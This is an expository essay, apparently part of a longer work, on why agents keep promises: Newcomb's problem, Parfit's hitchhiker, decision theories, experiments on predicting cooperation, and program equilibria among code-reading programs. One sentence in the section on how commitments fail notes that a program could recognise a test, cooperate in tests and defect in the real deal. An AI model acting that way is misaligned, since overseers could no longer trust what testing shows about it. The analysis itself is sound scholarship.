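When a plan leaks in time for the partner to react, the decision has an ordinary causal effect on what the partner does. It is harder to explain why Bob should be honest after Alice has already acted on her forecast.

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. A player faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000 and the opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if he expected her to take that box alone. If he is right with probability *q*, people who take one box average *q* million dollars, and people who take both average (1−*q*) million dollars plus $1,000. People who take one box therefore do better on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05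 per cent of the time.

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is closer to the trust game. A man's car breaks down in the desert at night. The only other driver will take him home for a reward, but the man can't pay until they get there. He is a poor liar, and he knows that once he is home he will have nothing to gain by paying. The driver can tell that he wouldn't pay and leaves him in the desert, but would take home a man who really would pay.

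Under causal decision theory, a person should choose the act with the best effects. Its defenders say a player in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes, because the million is already there or it isn't. A friend who could see into the opaque box would tell her to take both, whatever was inside. One-boxers do end up richer, but David Lewis replied that this is because the predictor reserves the million for people who choose irrationally. Each rich one-boxer's opaque box was already full, so she would have had $1,000 more by taking both. Likewise, once Alice has trusted Bob, he gets 1.5 by cheating and 1 by being honest, and nothing he does now can change her decision.

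The causal theorist can accept that it is advantageous to be the kind of person who takes one box. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that anyone who could bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. But when the time came, she would be carrying out a plan, not making a decision. In his view, an agent can't rationally decide to take one box, though a rational agent might end up taking one.

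Gauthier thought this separation was a mistake. He argued that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when the act itself leaves you worse off. That makes the honest hitchhiker rational throughout, which is attractive. But a disposition to carry out ruinous threats might also be beneficial, because it would deter most people. By the same reasoning, someone whose threat had failed ought to carry it out and ruin himself, which few people accept.

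The other reply changes the theory of choice so that the correlation between act and forecast counts. Under evidential decision theory, a person judges an act by what she should expect to be true if she does it. Taking one box is good evidence that the million is there, so she takes one box. This works for a player who moves without seeing what the predictor did. It doesn't help Alice and Bob, because Bob can see that Alice has trusted him, and it doesn't help the hitchhiker, because he knows he is home. Schwarz noticed that many of his one-boxing students would still take one box if both boxes were transparent, although evidential decision theory then recommends taking both.

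| Situation | Causal theory | Evidential theory | Choosing a policy in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both | Take one | Take one |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against an accurate predictor whose move is hidden | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Newcomb's problem with the million in plain view | Take both | Take both | Take one |
| The hitchhiker, once home | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |
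| The trust game, once Alice has trusted Bob | Cheat | Cheat | Be honest |

The last column covers theories in which a person asks what rule would have served her best, and then follows it even after learning which case she is in. One is the functional decision theory of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Andrew Critch's *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem* argues for a similar conclusion by looking for the flaw in the two-boxer's reasoning. If the predictor works by imagining the player in front of the boxes, the imagined player reasons exactly as the real one does. So when she sees a full box, she can't tell whether she is the real player or the imagined one, whose choice determines whether the real one gets the million. This argument applies only to a predictor who reproduces her reasoning, and not to a driver who reads the hitchhiker's blush without simulating anything.

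Schwarz objects that no disposition does best in every situation. In a variant he calls "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this variant, but people disposed to one-box in the original get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000. With these amounts, being disposed to one-box earns more only if the original problem is at least as common as the revenge version. Defenders of one-boxing sometimes call the revenge version unfair, and Schwarz answers that it treats two-boxers exactly as the original treats one-boxers.

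That seems logically right, but it turns the dispute into a factual one about which predictors people meet. Both camps would advise the hitchhiker to become someone who pays, if he can do it before the car breaks down. They disagree about whether he has a reason to pay once he is home and can still refuse. The causal theorist has the simpler argument, since refusing leaves the hitchhiker richer. The other camp replies that people who reason this way are left in the desert, because the driver predicts they won't pay.

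### Everyday prediction

A reader of Schwarz's post replied by citing Soares's claim that ordinary life is full of Newcomb-like problems. The reader added that vengeful demons are rare, but people often offer opportunities to someone whose character they have judged. Soares argues that people constantly reveal how they make decisions through their expressions, posture and habits, and that others use this when they choose an employee, a flatmate or a business partner. For example, a candidate who will be timid in an interview tends to look shy on the way in.

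Another comment under the post is more doubtful. Real people care about their partners, their integrity and their reputations, so someone who minds cheating may not face a Newcomb problem. Also, if the hitchhiker honestly means to pay when the driver picks them up and only thinks of a clever reason not to on the way home, the driver has nothing to detect at the time of the decision.

Critch accepts that real forecasts are poor but argues that they don't need to be good. If the predictor is accurate only 10 per cent of the time and otherwise fills the box at random, taking one box still gains $100,000 on average and costs $1,000. He concludes that anyone trusted by a person who has some sense of their character is in a weak version of the same problem, and should be loyal even if they already have the benefits.

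The example is favourable to the argument, because $1 million is a thousand times the $1,000 at stake. In the trust game above, *T* is only one and a half times *R*. Suppose Alice reads Bob perfectly with probability *m* and otherwise tosses a coin. Bob then does better by being honest if *m* is above 20 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent in Critch's example. People who know each other might reach 20 per cent, but it can't be taken for granted.

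In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Paul Christiano offers a rule for people who judge acts by their consequences. When he considers an option, he pretends that choosing it would cause everyone to know he is the kind of person who picks it. If he is thinking of breaking a promise, he weighs the harm of the other person having known beforehand that he would break it. If he is thinking of sharing a secret, he weighs the harm of never having been told it. The rule allows some promises to be broken, and he says he would probably lie if declining to answer would reveal something.

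Christiano doesn't believe that choices affect the past. Other people's expectations of him come from several sources:

- their experience of him
- their experience of people like him
- his reputation
- their reasoning about what he might do
- their reading of his character from what he says and how he behaves.

He thinks each source of people's expectations about him gives him some reason to act with integrity. His conduct affects his reputation and what people think of others like him, and being an honest person affects how he comes across. When someone predicts what he will do by thinking as he would, his choice and their prediction come from the same reasoning. He grants that a causal decision theorist would ignore this last reason. Because these sources together account for everything people expect of him, he argues, pretending that everyone learns his choice leads to about the same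 decisions as adding up the separate reasons.

The calculation is correct only if the future resembles the past. Bob's reputation may explain most of Alice's trust in him today, but his choice today can only affect what later partners think of him. In his last deal, reputation gives him no reason to be honest, so any remaining reason must come from what Alice can observe or infer about him now.

Christiano also argues that bad behaviour that is rarely noticed matters more than it seems to. If Alice has a 5 per cent chance of noticing that Bob has behaved badly, instead of a 50 per cent chance, Christiano expects her to react about ten times as strongly when she does notice. Bob should therefore care about as much in either case. Alice needs a penalty ten times as large to deter behaviour she is a tenth as likely to notice. She also sees a tenth as many examples of it, so each one affects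 her opinion more. And people tend to see cheating that would probably have gone unnoticed as better evidence of someone's real character.

The deterrence argument shows how strongly Alice would have to react, but she may not be able to react that strongly. If the worst she can do is stop dealing with Bob, and she would already do that for an ordinary offence, she has no harsher response left. The character argument is more convincing, because a man who cheats only when he feels safe has shown that the risk of detection was what restrained him. Christiano accepts that none of this applies if there is no chance of anyone ever finding out, but thinks such cases are very unusual.

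Under his original rule, he was also willing to harm someone who had wronged him because they thought it was safe, even if he gained nothing directly. Six years later he wrote that he had become more hesitant about retaliation and was mostly unwilling to do this unless people had opted in, for example by signing a contract or putting down a deposit. He also relied less on consequences to justify integrity, though he still endorsed the principle.

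### Objections to integrity as a calculation

One commenter on Christiano's post argued that an ideal utilitarian needs no separate notion of integrity, because she already considers how breaking her word will affect what people think of her and how they will act. Christiano replied that an ideal utilitarian should want to stop being one, and gave Parfit's hitchhiker as the standard example. The commenter is right about every consequence that follows from the act, which includes most of what people mean by reputation. The hitchhiker's problem is that his refusal to pay would have no bad consequences, and the driver knows it. So a separate notion of integrity adds something to good forecasting only to the extent that others can judge a person before she acts.

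*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* raises the opposite worry, that integrity adopted for its usefulness isn't reliable enough. It describes two surgeons in a city short of organs for transplant. Neither would kill a patient for his organs, Andrew because he finds murder unthinkable and Bob because he thinks the risk of discovery is too great. Most people would presumably choose Andrew as their surgeon, since Bob would kill if he underestimated the risk or correctly judged that there was none. The same worry applies to someone who keeps promises because being a promise-keeper is useful, since she might come across a good argument for an exception. The essay therefore recommends that consequentialists come to feel that some acts are simply wrong, so deeply that they couldn't easily undo the feeling.

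Readers asked why Bob shouldn't just pretend, and how anyone could make such a change or prove it to others. The essay assumes that people can at least sometimes tell the difference, but it offers no data. There is some evidence that people care how others reach a decision. In 2016 Jillian Jordan and colleagues ran two experiments in which subjects could help someone without first checking the exact cost, or after only briefly considering it. Subjects who helped this way earned more trust from other participants than those who weighed the cost first, and they did prove more trustworthy. But subjects were also more likely to help this way when others could see how they decided, so some of them evidently did it to avoid looking calculating.

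Benjamin Ross Hoffman, in *Taking integrity literally*, objects that a person who acts as if everyone could see her choices is at the mercy of what everyone wants. His example is someone hiding Anne Frank's family from the Nazis. Christiano had replied that such a person needn't imagine revealing that she is a dissident, only that she would behave subversively if she were one. Hoffman answers that letting people believe even this was unsafe under the Nazis. He wants a principled way to exclude hostile influence before the calculation starts. His objection applies whenever a person's incentive to act a certain way comes from someone else's prediction of how she will act. In the trust game, Alice gives people a reason to be honest by rewarding those she expects to be honest. She could give them a reason to inform on their neighbours in the same way.

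### How well people can tell

Experiments are needed to measure *a* and *b* in the condition *aR* > *bT*. In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let groups of three strangers talk for half an hour before playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The strangers could make unenforceable promises, and afterwards they predicted one another's choices better than chance. Jeannette Brosig found the same result even after excluding predictions about people who had announced that they would defect, and Lawrence Ian Reed and colleagues also confirmed it.

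Subjects who can discuss the game beforehand may predict each other's choices by detecting lies rather than by recognising cooperative people. Manson and colleagues therefore had 105 students talk in threes for ten minutes without knowing that a game would follow. Each student then chose, separately for each of the other two, whether to keep $3 or give it to that person, who would receive double. The students cooperated in 66 per cent of their choices. When they guessed how the others had treated them, they were right 109 times out of 206, close to the 108.1 expected by chance.

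Cooperation would pay in that game only if a cooperator were over 50 percentage points more likely than a defector to receive the partner's $6. If partners simply acted on their forecasts, those forecasts would have to be right more than 75 per cent of the time. The students were right 53 per cent of the time. They seem to have guessed from their own behaviour, because 87 per cent of their guesses matched what they had just done to the same person. Making their own choices first may have encouraged this.

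People who watched the conversations on video did little better. Those who didn't know in advance about the game were right 228 times out of 409, compared with 210 expected by chance. Those who did know were no better than chance. Four gestures that an earlier study had linked to defection, including crossed arms and touching the face, did not predict it in this one.

Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They filmed 94 students just before each round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked 422 people around the world to guess what each student would do. Some raters saw a two- or three-second video, some a photograph, some only a label giving the student's gender, and some only an identification number. First-round guesses were better than chance when raters had a label,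 photograph or video, but they were no more accurate with a photograph than with a label, or with a video than with a photograph.

So the raters may have needed to know only that women cooperated more often than men (86 per cent to 61). This helps the raters predict, but it gives an individual player no reason to cooperate, because his choice doesn't change his gender. The overall rate of correct guesses can also mislead. About three quarters of the students cooperated in the first round, so a rater who always said "cooperate" would have been right about three times in four without distinguishing cooperators from defectors at all.

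Guesses about the second round were more accurate, because raters then knew what had happened in the first. This was a repeated game, so it provides limited evidence about one-shot prediction, but it suggests that a single past action predicts behaviour better than a face does. In their review of earlier work, Schniter and Shields list three studies that found accurate prediction and twelve with mixed or negative results. Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024) tested still photographs and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*. The positive results come mostly from people who met face to face and could talk about the game, so much of the information may come from promises and the way people make them.

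Prediction is probably not the only thing that keeps people honest in one-shot games. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) studied the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants each choose to split a prize or steal it. Stealing from someone who splits always pays twice as much as splitting with them. If contestants were weighing only *aR* against *bT*, the size of the prize would make no difference, yet they cooperated less when it was larger. That fits an inner reluctance to cheat that a big enough prize can outweigh. Contestants also cooperated less with people who had told a certain kind of lie, but not with other liars.

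### When people think someone has predicted them

A forecast can affect behaviour only if people take it into account. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies based on Newcomb's problem, with 1,305 participants. Participants could take one box or both. One box always held $1. They were told that the other held $3 if an AI system had predicted they would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In a control condition, a random device determined what that box held. In the first study, 41 per cent took one box when the AI was the predictor, compared with 26 per cent in the control. In the second, the figures were 42 to 45 per cent and 15 per cent. Across both studies, the AI's supposed prediction multiplied the odds of taking one box by 3.39.

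Human predictors had a similar effect. In made-up scenarios about a job interview, a data plan and freelance work, people made the one-box choice 37 per cent of the time when a human expert had predicted their choice, 27 per cent when an AI had, and 11 per cent when nobody had.

The AI made no real predictions, so the results show how people respond to the idea of a predictor, not how well anyone can predict. In the first study, the AI "predicted" that everyone would take one box, and anyone who took both got $4. Participants learned that the contents were fixed, but a minority still took only one box and gave up the extra dollar. In another study with five rounds, 31 per cent took one box in the last round even though the AI had always predicted that they would take both.

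Naito and Shirado explain this by evidential reasoning, in which people treat their own choice as a sign of what the AI predicted. This explanation fits the data only partly. With these payoffs, evidential reasoning favours one-boxing only if the predictor is right more than two thirds of the time. In the second study, participants estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62 per cent on average, and one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates. Some participants may have felt that the AI would predict their choice correctly, without working out whether it was accurate enough to make one-boxing the better choice.

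Something similar may happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where people tend to expect others to choose as they do. *Cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma* cites Melissa Acevedo and Joachim Krueger, who attribute this partly to evidential reasoning. A cooperator may take her own cooperation as a sign that her partner will cooperate too. But the paper also cites Rachel Croson's finding that people asked to guess their partner's choice then cooperated about 30 per cent less than people who weren't asked. If people cooperated because of the correlation, thinking about their partner should have made them more willing to cooperate. Perhaps it reminded them that their partner's choice didn't depend on theirs.

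## Binding commitments: readable code, contracts and mediators

No matter how well Alice predicts Bob, he can still cheat once she has trusted him, and philosophers disagree about whether he then has a reason not to. The disagreement doesn't matter if Bob can bind himself beforehand in a way Alice can check.

In the trust game, a simple commitment is enough. If Bob gives up the option of cheating, Alice can safely trust him and both gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Bob binds himself to cooperate whatever happens, Alice does best to defect, and he loses *l*. He needs a conditional commitment, which binds him to cooperate only if Alice is bound to cooperate too. But Alice wants the same condition in hers, so each commitment depends on the other, and it isn't obvious what the two together require.

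### Cooperating only with a copy

One way for players to make binding commitments is for each to submit a computer program that reads the other's program and then chooses an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits the idea to a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard and its formal development to Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004.

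Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When Alice and Bob both submit this program, each earns 1. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she earns at most 0, so she has no reason to switch. This works for any *g* and *l* and needs no later rounds. Bob never risks losing *l*, because his program cooperates only with a program that will cooperate in return.

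The same method can support many other outcomes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, state Tennenholtz's folk theorem: programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that payoff is 0. With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1, Alice's and Bob's programs could recognise each other, after which Alice's cooperates and Bob's defects at random a quarter of the time. Alice averages 0.5, as in the lopsided repeated game, and accepts this because any other program would earn her at most 0. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium. Readable code can therefore replace repetition, but players still face the same problem of too many equilibria.

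The result extends to conditional commitments in general, not just computer code. In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved that for any two-player game, a single set of simple commitment devices can sustain every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what they could secure alone. The commitments are voluntary, since each player can still choose to play the original game without committing.

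Tennenholtz's program is brittle because it checks how the other program is written and ignores what it does. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, a 2016 paper on programs of this kind, points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect against it. If two groups of programmers independently had the same idea, their programs would probably defect against each other. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* finds the same weakness in other commitment devices that check the identity of the partner's device. The check avoids circularity, but it rules out cooperation with a different device that would make the same decisions.

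### Looking for a proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a mathematical proof. Their program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the proof system proves only true statements, no other program can exploit this one, because there is no proof that a defector will cooperate.

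It is harder to see what happens when two of these programs meet. Each cooperates only after finding a proof that the other will, so it looks as if both searches must fail. In fact both succeed, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns statements for which a proof system can show "if this statement has a proof, then it is true". According to the theorem, the system can show this only for statements that it can also prove outright. For two copies of the program, the argument goes as follows:

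1. Take the statement "this program cooperates with its copy".
2. If the statement had a proof, the program's search would find it and the program would cooperate, so the statement would be true.
3. Step 2 follows from the program's code, so the proof system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove the statement itself.
5. Both searches find the proof, and both programs cooperate.

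An unlimited search for proofs could run forever, so a real program has to limit its search. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that two copies still cooperate if they consider only proofs up to some large enough length. In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell proposed a variant that needs to prove less. It cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's.

The basic proof-seeking program also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, although it could earn *g* more by defecting against them. Bárász and colleagues' "prudent" version avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

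### Running the other program

Proofs are of little use if the other program is something like a large neural network, about which nobody can prove much. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) instead proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that action. Without the random cooperation, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

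Against this program, a constant defector gets 1+*g* with probability ε and 0 otherwise, for an average of ε(1+*g*). Cooperating earns 1, so constant defection doesn't pay if

ε ≤ 1/(1+*g*).

With *g* = 0.5, ε can be as high as two thirds. If δ = 1−ε, the condition becomes δ ≥ *g*/(1+*g*), which is the grim-trigger threshold for a fixed partner.

The two thresholds agree because the nested simulations work like the rounds of a repeated game. When two simulating programs meet, Alice's runs Bob's with probability δ, the simulated copy of Bob's runs Alice's with probability δ, and so on until one of them cooperates without simulating. That innermost program corresponds to the first round, in which tit-for-tat cooperates. Every other program copies the action of the program it simulates, as tit-for-tat copies its partner's last move, and only the outermost action is actually played. With ε =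 0.1, the chain is ten levels long on average, the same as the average length of a repeated game with δ = 0.9.

Cooper and colleagues prove a general version of this correspondence for programs that can use a shared source of random numbers. If all players but one submit simulating programs with the same ε, and the remaining player submits any program that lets the others finish running, each player's expected payoff is ε times their total payoff in a matching repeated game. A constant defector facing tit-for-tat earns 1+*g* once and then nothing, so the expected payoff is again ε(1+*g*).

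Bob could also submit a program that defects only some of the time. If it defects with probability *q*, it earns

1 + *q*[*g* − δ(1+*l*)] + *q*²δ(*l*−*g*).

When *g* is at most *l*, if constant defection does no better than cooperating, neither does any other value of *q*. When *g* is greater than *l*, rare defection is harder to deter than constant defection, and δ must be at least *g*/(1+*l*). Suppose *g* = 0.6, *l* = 0.4 and ε = 0.6. Cooperating earns 1, constant defection earns 0.96, and defecting a quarter of the time earns 1.005. Deterring defection at every rate requires ε to be at most about 0.57. The same condition on δ deters a single defection against tit-for-tat, which gains *g* now and loses 1+*l* in the next round. Some positive ε always meets it, because *g* is less than 1+*l*.

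With three players, if each program ran both of the others, every run would start 2−2ε new ones on average, and the process might never end if ε is below a half. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program first draw its own place in the imagined history and then run the others at earlier places, so the chain has to end. With shared random numbers, such programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than the minimum the others could hold them to.

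Without shared random numbers, some of these equilibria disappear. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14, but if two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate's program defects three quarters of the time. The other two programs simulate it separately, so one may see it defect while the other sees it cooperate. The lawyer is useful only if both hire him, and that happens at most nine times in sixteen. The defector then averages 10.75. If the other two respond by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66, so cooperation by all three isn't an equilibrium. This problem doesn't arise when each player's action adds a fixed amount to everybody's payoff, as in the trade in caps.

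The table compares how the four programs treat different partners.

| Program | A reworded version of itself | A constant cooperator | A constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-checking | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Proof-seeking | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Prudent | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Simulating | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates with probability ε |

Programs of different kinds can also cooperate. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the proof-seeking program, Critch, Dennis and Russell's variant, the prudent program and the simulating program all cooperate in any pairing. For this to hold, the prudent program must accept proof that its partner would defect against a constant defector with probability 1−ε, because the simulating program sometimes cooperates even with a constant defector.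 Programmers therefore don't need to agree on a method in advance, as long as their programs don't check for exact copies.

### Contracts and mediators

People who can't delegate a deal to a program can sign a contract. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that anyone who defects pays the other an amount *F*. If *F* is more than *g*, neither gains by defecting on a partner who cooperates. Cooperation is then an equilibrium, but it can still be risky. With *g* = 0.5, *l* = 1 and *F* = 0.7, a lone defector gets 0.8 and a lone cooperator gets −0.3, while two defectors' payments cancel out. The game is now a stag hunt, and Alice should cooperate only if she is more than 60 per cent sure that Bob will. If *F* is also greater than *l*, she does better by cooperating whatever he does. If a court can establish who cheated only half the time, the penalty has to be twice as large.

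The contract also needs someone to enforce it. A court can seize property, but only if it can find the person and they own enough to pay. If both sides leave deposits with a third party beforehand, nobody has to collect money from them later. A "smart contract", a program that controls the deposits and runs on computers neither side controls, can make the payment automatically, but it needs reliable information about whether the goods arrived. A contract may also bind Alice and Bob only because its enforcer, like the law merchant, would lose future fees by acting dishonestly.

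Mediators work without penalties. In *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (2009), Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz study a reliable third party that can act for any player who asks it to but has no power over the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator could announce that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for anyone who delegates alone. If Bob delegates, Alice gets 1 by delegating and at most 0 otherwise. If he doesn't, the mediator defects for her, as she would have done herself. So delegating never leaves her worse off, however little she trusts Bob. She does have to trust the mediator, and it must be able to make both players' moves, which is easier with bids in an online auction than with two merchants shipping goods.

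### How commitments fail

A conditional commitment works only if other agents can understand it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, describe neural networks as millions of numbers that other agents can't interpret. Even for ordinary code, no method can verify what every program will do. Lin and colleagues therefore have agents write their strategies as readable code and use language models to interpret it approximately. This worked in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, where the players had little to gain by deceiving each other.

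*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs could read their opponents' code. The three best entries ignored that code and played at random. In Glass's own tournament, the strategies were short documents in plain English. One player had money to share or keep, and a language model read both players' documents and decided which choice the first player's document implied. Of the nine strategies, always sharing finished eighth and always keeping the money finished last.

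Plain language is easier to recognise than an exact text, but a reader can still misread it. In Glass's game, a strategy loses about five times as much when a partner wrongly refuses to share with it as when it shares by mistake. A document must also specify what happens when two conditions refer to each other. If each player will share only with someone who would share with them, mutual sharing and mutual refusal both fit the conditions. Löb's theorem and the simulating program's outright cooperation each resolve this for programs, but a vague document may leave the choice to the reader.

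Understanding Bob's code doesn't help Alice if he can replace it after she has inspected it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where both players can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the partner but takes whatever action they want. It proves that the pure-strategy equilibria then have the same outcomes as those of the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. Alice therefore needs some guarantee that the program she read is the one that will run. Testing it on sample cases isn't enough if Bob's program can recognise a test, because it could cooperate in the tests and defect in the real deal.

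Reliable commitments can cause trouble when players make them too early. Suppose Alice publishes her program before Bob writes his, with *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1. Her program defects 49 per cent of the time against a program that always cooperates with it, and all the time against any other. If Bob's program always cooperates, he earns 0.02, more than the 0 he gets otherwise, and Alice earns about 1.25. Bob would like to do the same to her, so each has a reason to commit first. If both commit to such programs before seeing the other's, neither program always cooperates with the other, so both defect. In a game of chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome, they would have done better without commitments.

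Payment contracts have a similar weakness. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that when players can make binding offers of payment before a game, the result isn't always efficient, even if contracts cost nothing and everyone knows the payoffs. Players can use their offers to improve their own share as well as to encourage cooperation.

### Partial access

Alice may know something about Bob's program without being able to read all of it. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues give each program only a number measuring how similar the two programs are. This extends the debate over Newcomb's problem, which is mostly about exact copies, to partners who are merely similar.

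Suppose both players see the same signal, "similar" or "different", and submit programs that cooperate only when it reads "similar". It reads "similar" with probability *a* for two such programs, and with probability *b* if one of them is replaced by a constant defector. Two conditional cooperators earn *a* each on average, while the defector earns *b*(1+*g*). Switching to constant defection therefore gains nothing if *a*/*b* is at least 1+*g*, which is much like the condition for a predictor in the trust game. With *g* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.9, *b* can be as high as 0.6. The similarity measure must also respond to changes in whatever part of a program makes it defect. Otherwise Bob can again swap his code undetected.

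Duclaux and colleagues' model allows more general kinds of partial information. Each program receives a belief, which is a probability for each program the partner might have submitted. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with under full information have a high enough total probability. The probability it requires is called its caution. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the partner's identity that the information removes, from 0 for no information to 1 for exact identification.

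They tested eight programs, including the proof-seeking one, in a Prisoner's Dilemma where *g* and *l* are both 0.5. At full transparency, mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but in simulations where successful programs became more common, every population ended up fully cooperative. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player used the proof-seeking program at least one time in nine.

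With partial information, cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. When programs required a probability of 0.8 before cooperating, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The critical level depended on caution and on the type of information:

| Probability required before cooperating | Information | Transparency needed for full cooperation |
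|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | How similarly the programs behave | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | How similar their code is | 0.07 |
| 1 | Either | 1 |

Cautious programs are harder to fool, but they need more information about each other before they can cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues found that more transparency generally supported more cooperation, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency, where populations cycled. Some of these results assume a particular answer to an unsolved question about the length of proofs. If that assumption is wrong, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold.

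The finding comes from simulations with a small set of programs, and Duclaux and colleagues don't prove that more transparency always helps. More transparency changes what each program learns about its partner, and so may change how the program itself acts. In Heller and Mohlin's model, seeing both sides of past deals can destroy cooperation that seeing one side would support, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

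## Reputation and commitment compared

Bob can give Alice a reason to trust him by having a good record that cheating would ruin, or by binding himself so that he can't cheat or can't profit from cheating. The table compares the two. "Reputation" here means only the incentive that a record provides.

| | Reputation | Binding commitment |
|---|---|---|
| What must others observe? | Who Bob is, and enough of his past conduct | The terms or code, and proof that they will apply |
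| Who enforces it? | Later partners, by no longer trusting him | A court, a deposit holder, a mediator or the program itself |
| Is a single round enough? | No | Yes |
| What happens in unforeseen cases? | Partners judge his conduct afterwards | The terms apply even if they fit badly, or they don't cover the case |
| What does an error cost? | Trust, which both sides lose | A wrong payment or action, which may be hard to reverse |
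| Do bad equilibria remain? | Yes | Yes, until both sides have signed a strong enough contract |

Bad equilibria can remain even when players can make binding commitments, because everyone can refuse to sign a contract or submit a program that always defects. Once both players have signed a contract, it removes these equilibria if the penalty exceeds both *g* and *l*. No record of past play can remove them in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

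Errors hurt honest people badly under both systems. If δ is 0.9 and partners punish cheats permanently, an honest Bob loses 9 rounds' worth of cooperation after a mistaken report. He loses only 3.7 under a five-round punishment, but that punishment also deters only temptations up to 3.7. A fine of 3.7 deters the same temptations, and Bob loses the same amount if a court convicts him by mistake. However, the fine goes to his partner, so the pair loses nothing in total, whereas partners who stop cooperating with Bob also lose their own gains from dealing with him.

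### The limit on stakes

Suppose cooperation is worth 1 to Bob in every later round, and nobody will cooperate with him again if he cheats. Cheating then costs him

δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1−δ).

The largest temptation *g* that Bob's record can deter is δ/(1−δ), which is 1 at δ = 0.5, 4 at δ = 0.8, 9 at δ = 0.9 and 99 at δ = 0.99. The grim-trigger condition, δ ≥ *g*/(1+*g*), is the same limit solved for δ. The calculation assumes that Bob can't escape his record by taking a new name.

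The limit depends on how large a deal is compared with Bob's usual business. If all his deals become ten times larger, his gain from cheating and his loss both grow tenfold, so the balance between them stays the same. The risk of cheating rises when a single deal is much larger than those that will follow. At δ = 0.9, an agent who earns 10 a season from honest trade can be trusted with goods worth 80, but not 200.

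A wider audience raises the limit on the temptation that reputation can deter. If Bob deals with five partners in every round and they all hear when he cheats, he stands to lose 45 instead of 9. If he cheated at all, he would cheat all five at once, since cheating one would ruin his reputation with the rest. The loss must therefore outweigh the five temptations combined. If the temptation is 0.5 in four of the deals, reputation can still deter a temptation of up to 43 in the fifth.

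Players who foresee an excessive temptation may agree not to rely on each other in that round. Suppose this happens one round in ten, and nobody thinks worse of a player who defects in those rounds. Future cooperation is then worth a tenth less, so the limit in the other rounds falls from 9 to 8.1.

A binding device has no such limit, because it doesn't depend on later rounds. A program that cooperates with its copy does so whether the temptation is 0.5 or 5,000, and even in Bob's last deal. Contracts have a practical limit, since the penalty must exceed the temptation and Bob must be able to pay it.

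### Situations that have not come up

A record shows only what Bob did in situations he has already faced. At δ = 0.9, a selfish Bob who wants to protect his reputation acts exactly like an honest one as long as temptations stay below 9, so Alice can't tell which he is from his honesty in small deals. If she offers him a deal with a temptation of 20, only an honest Bob will keep his word.

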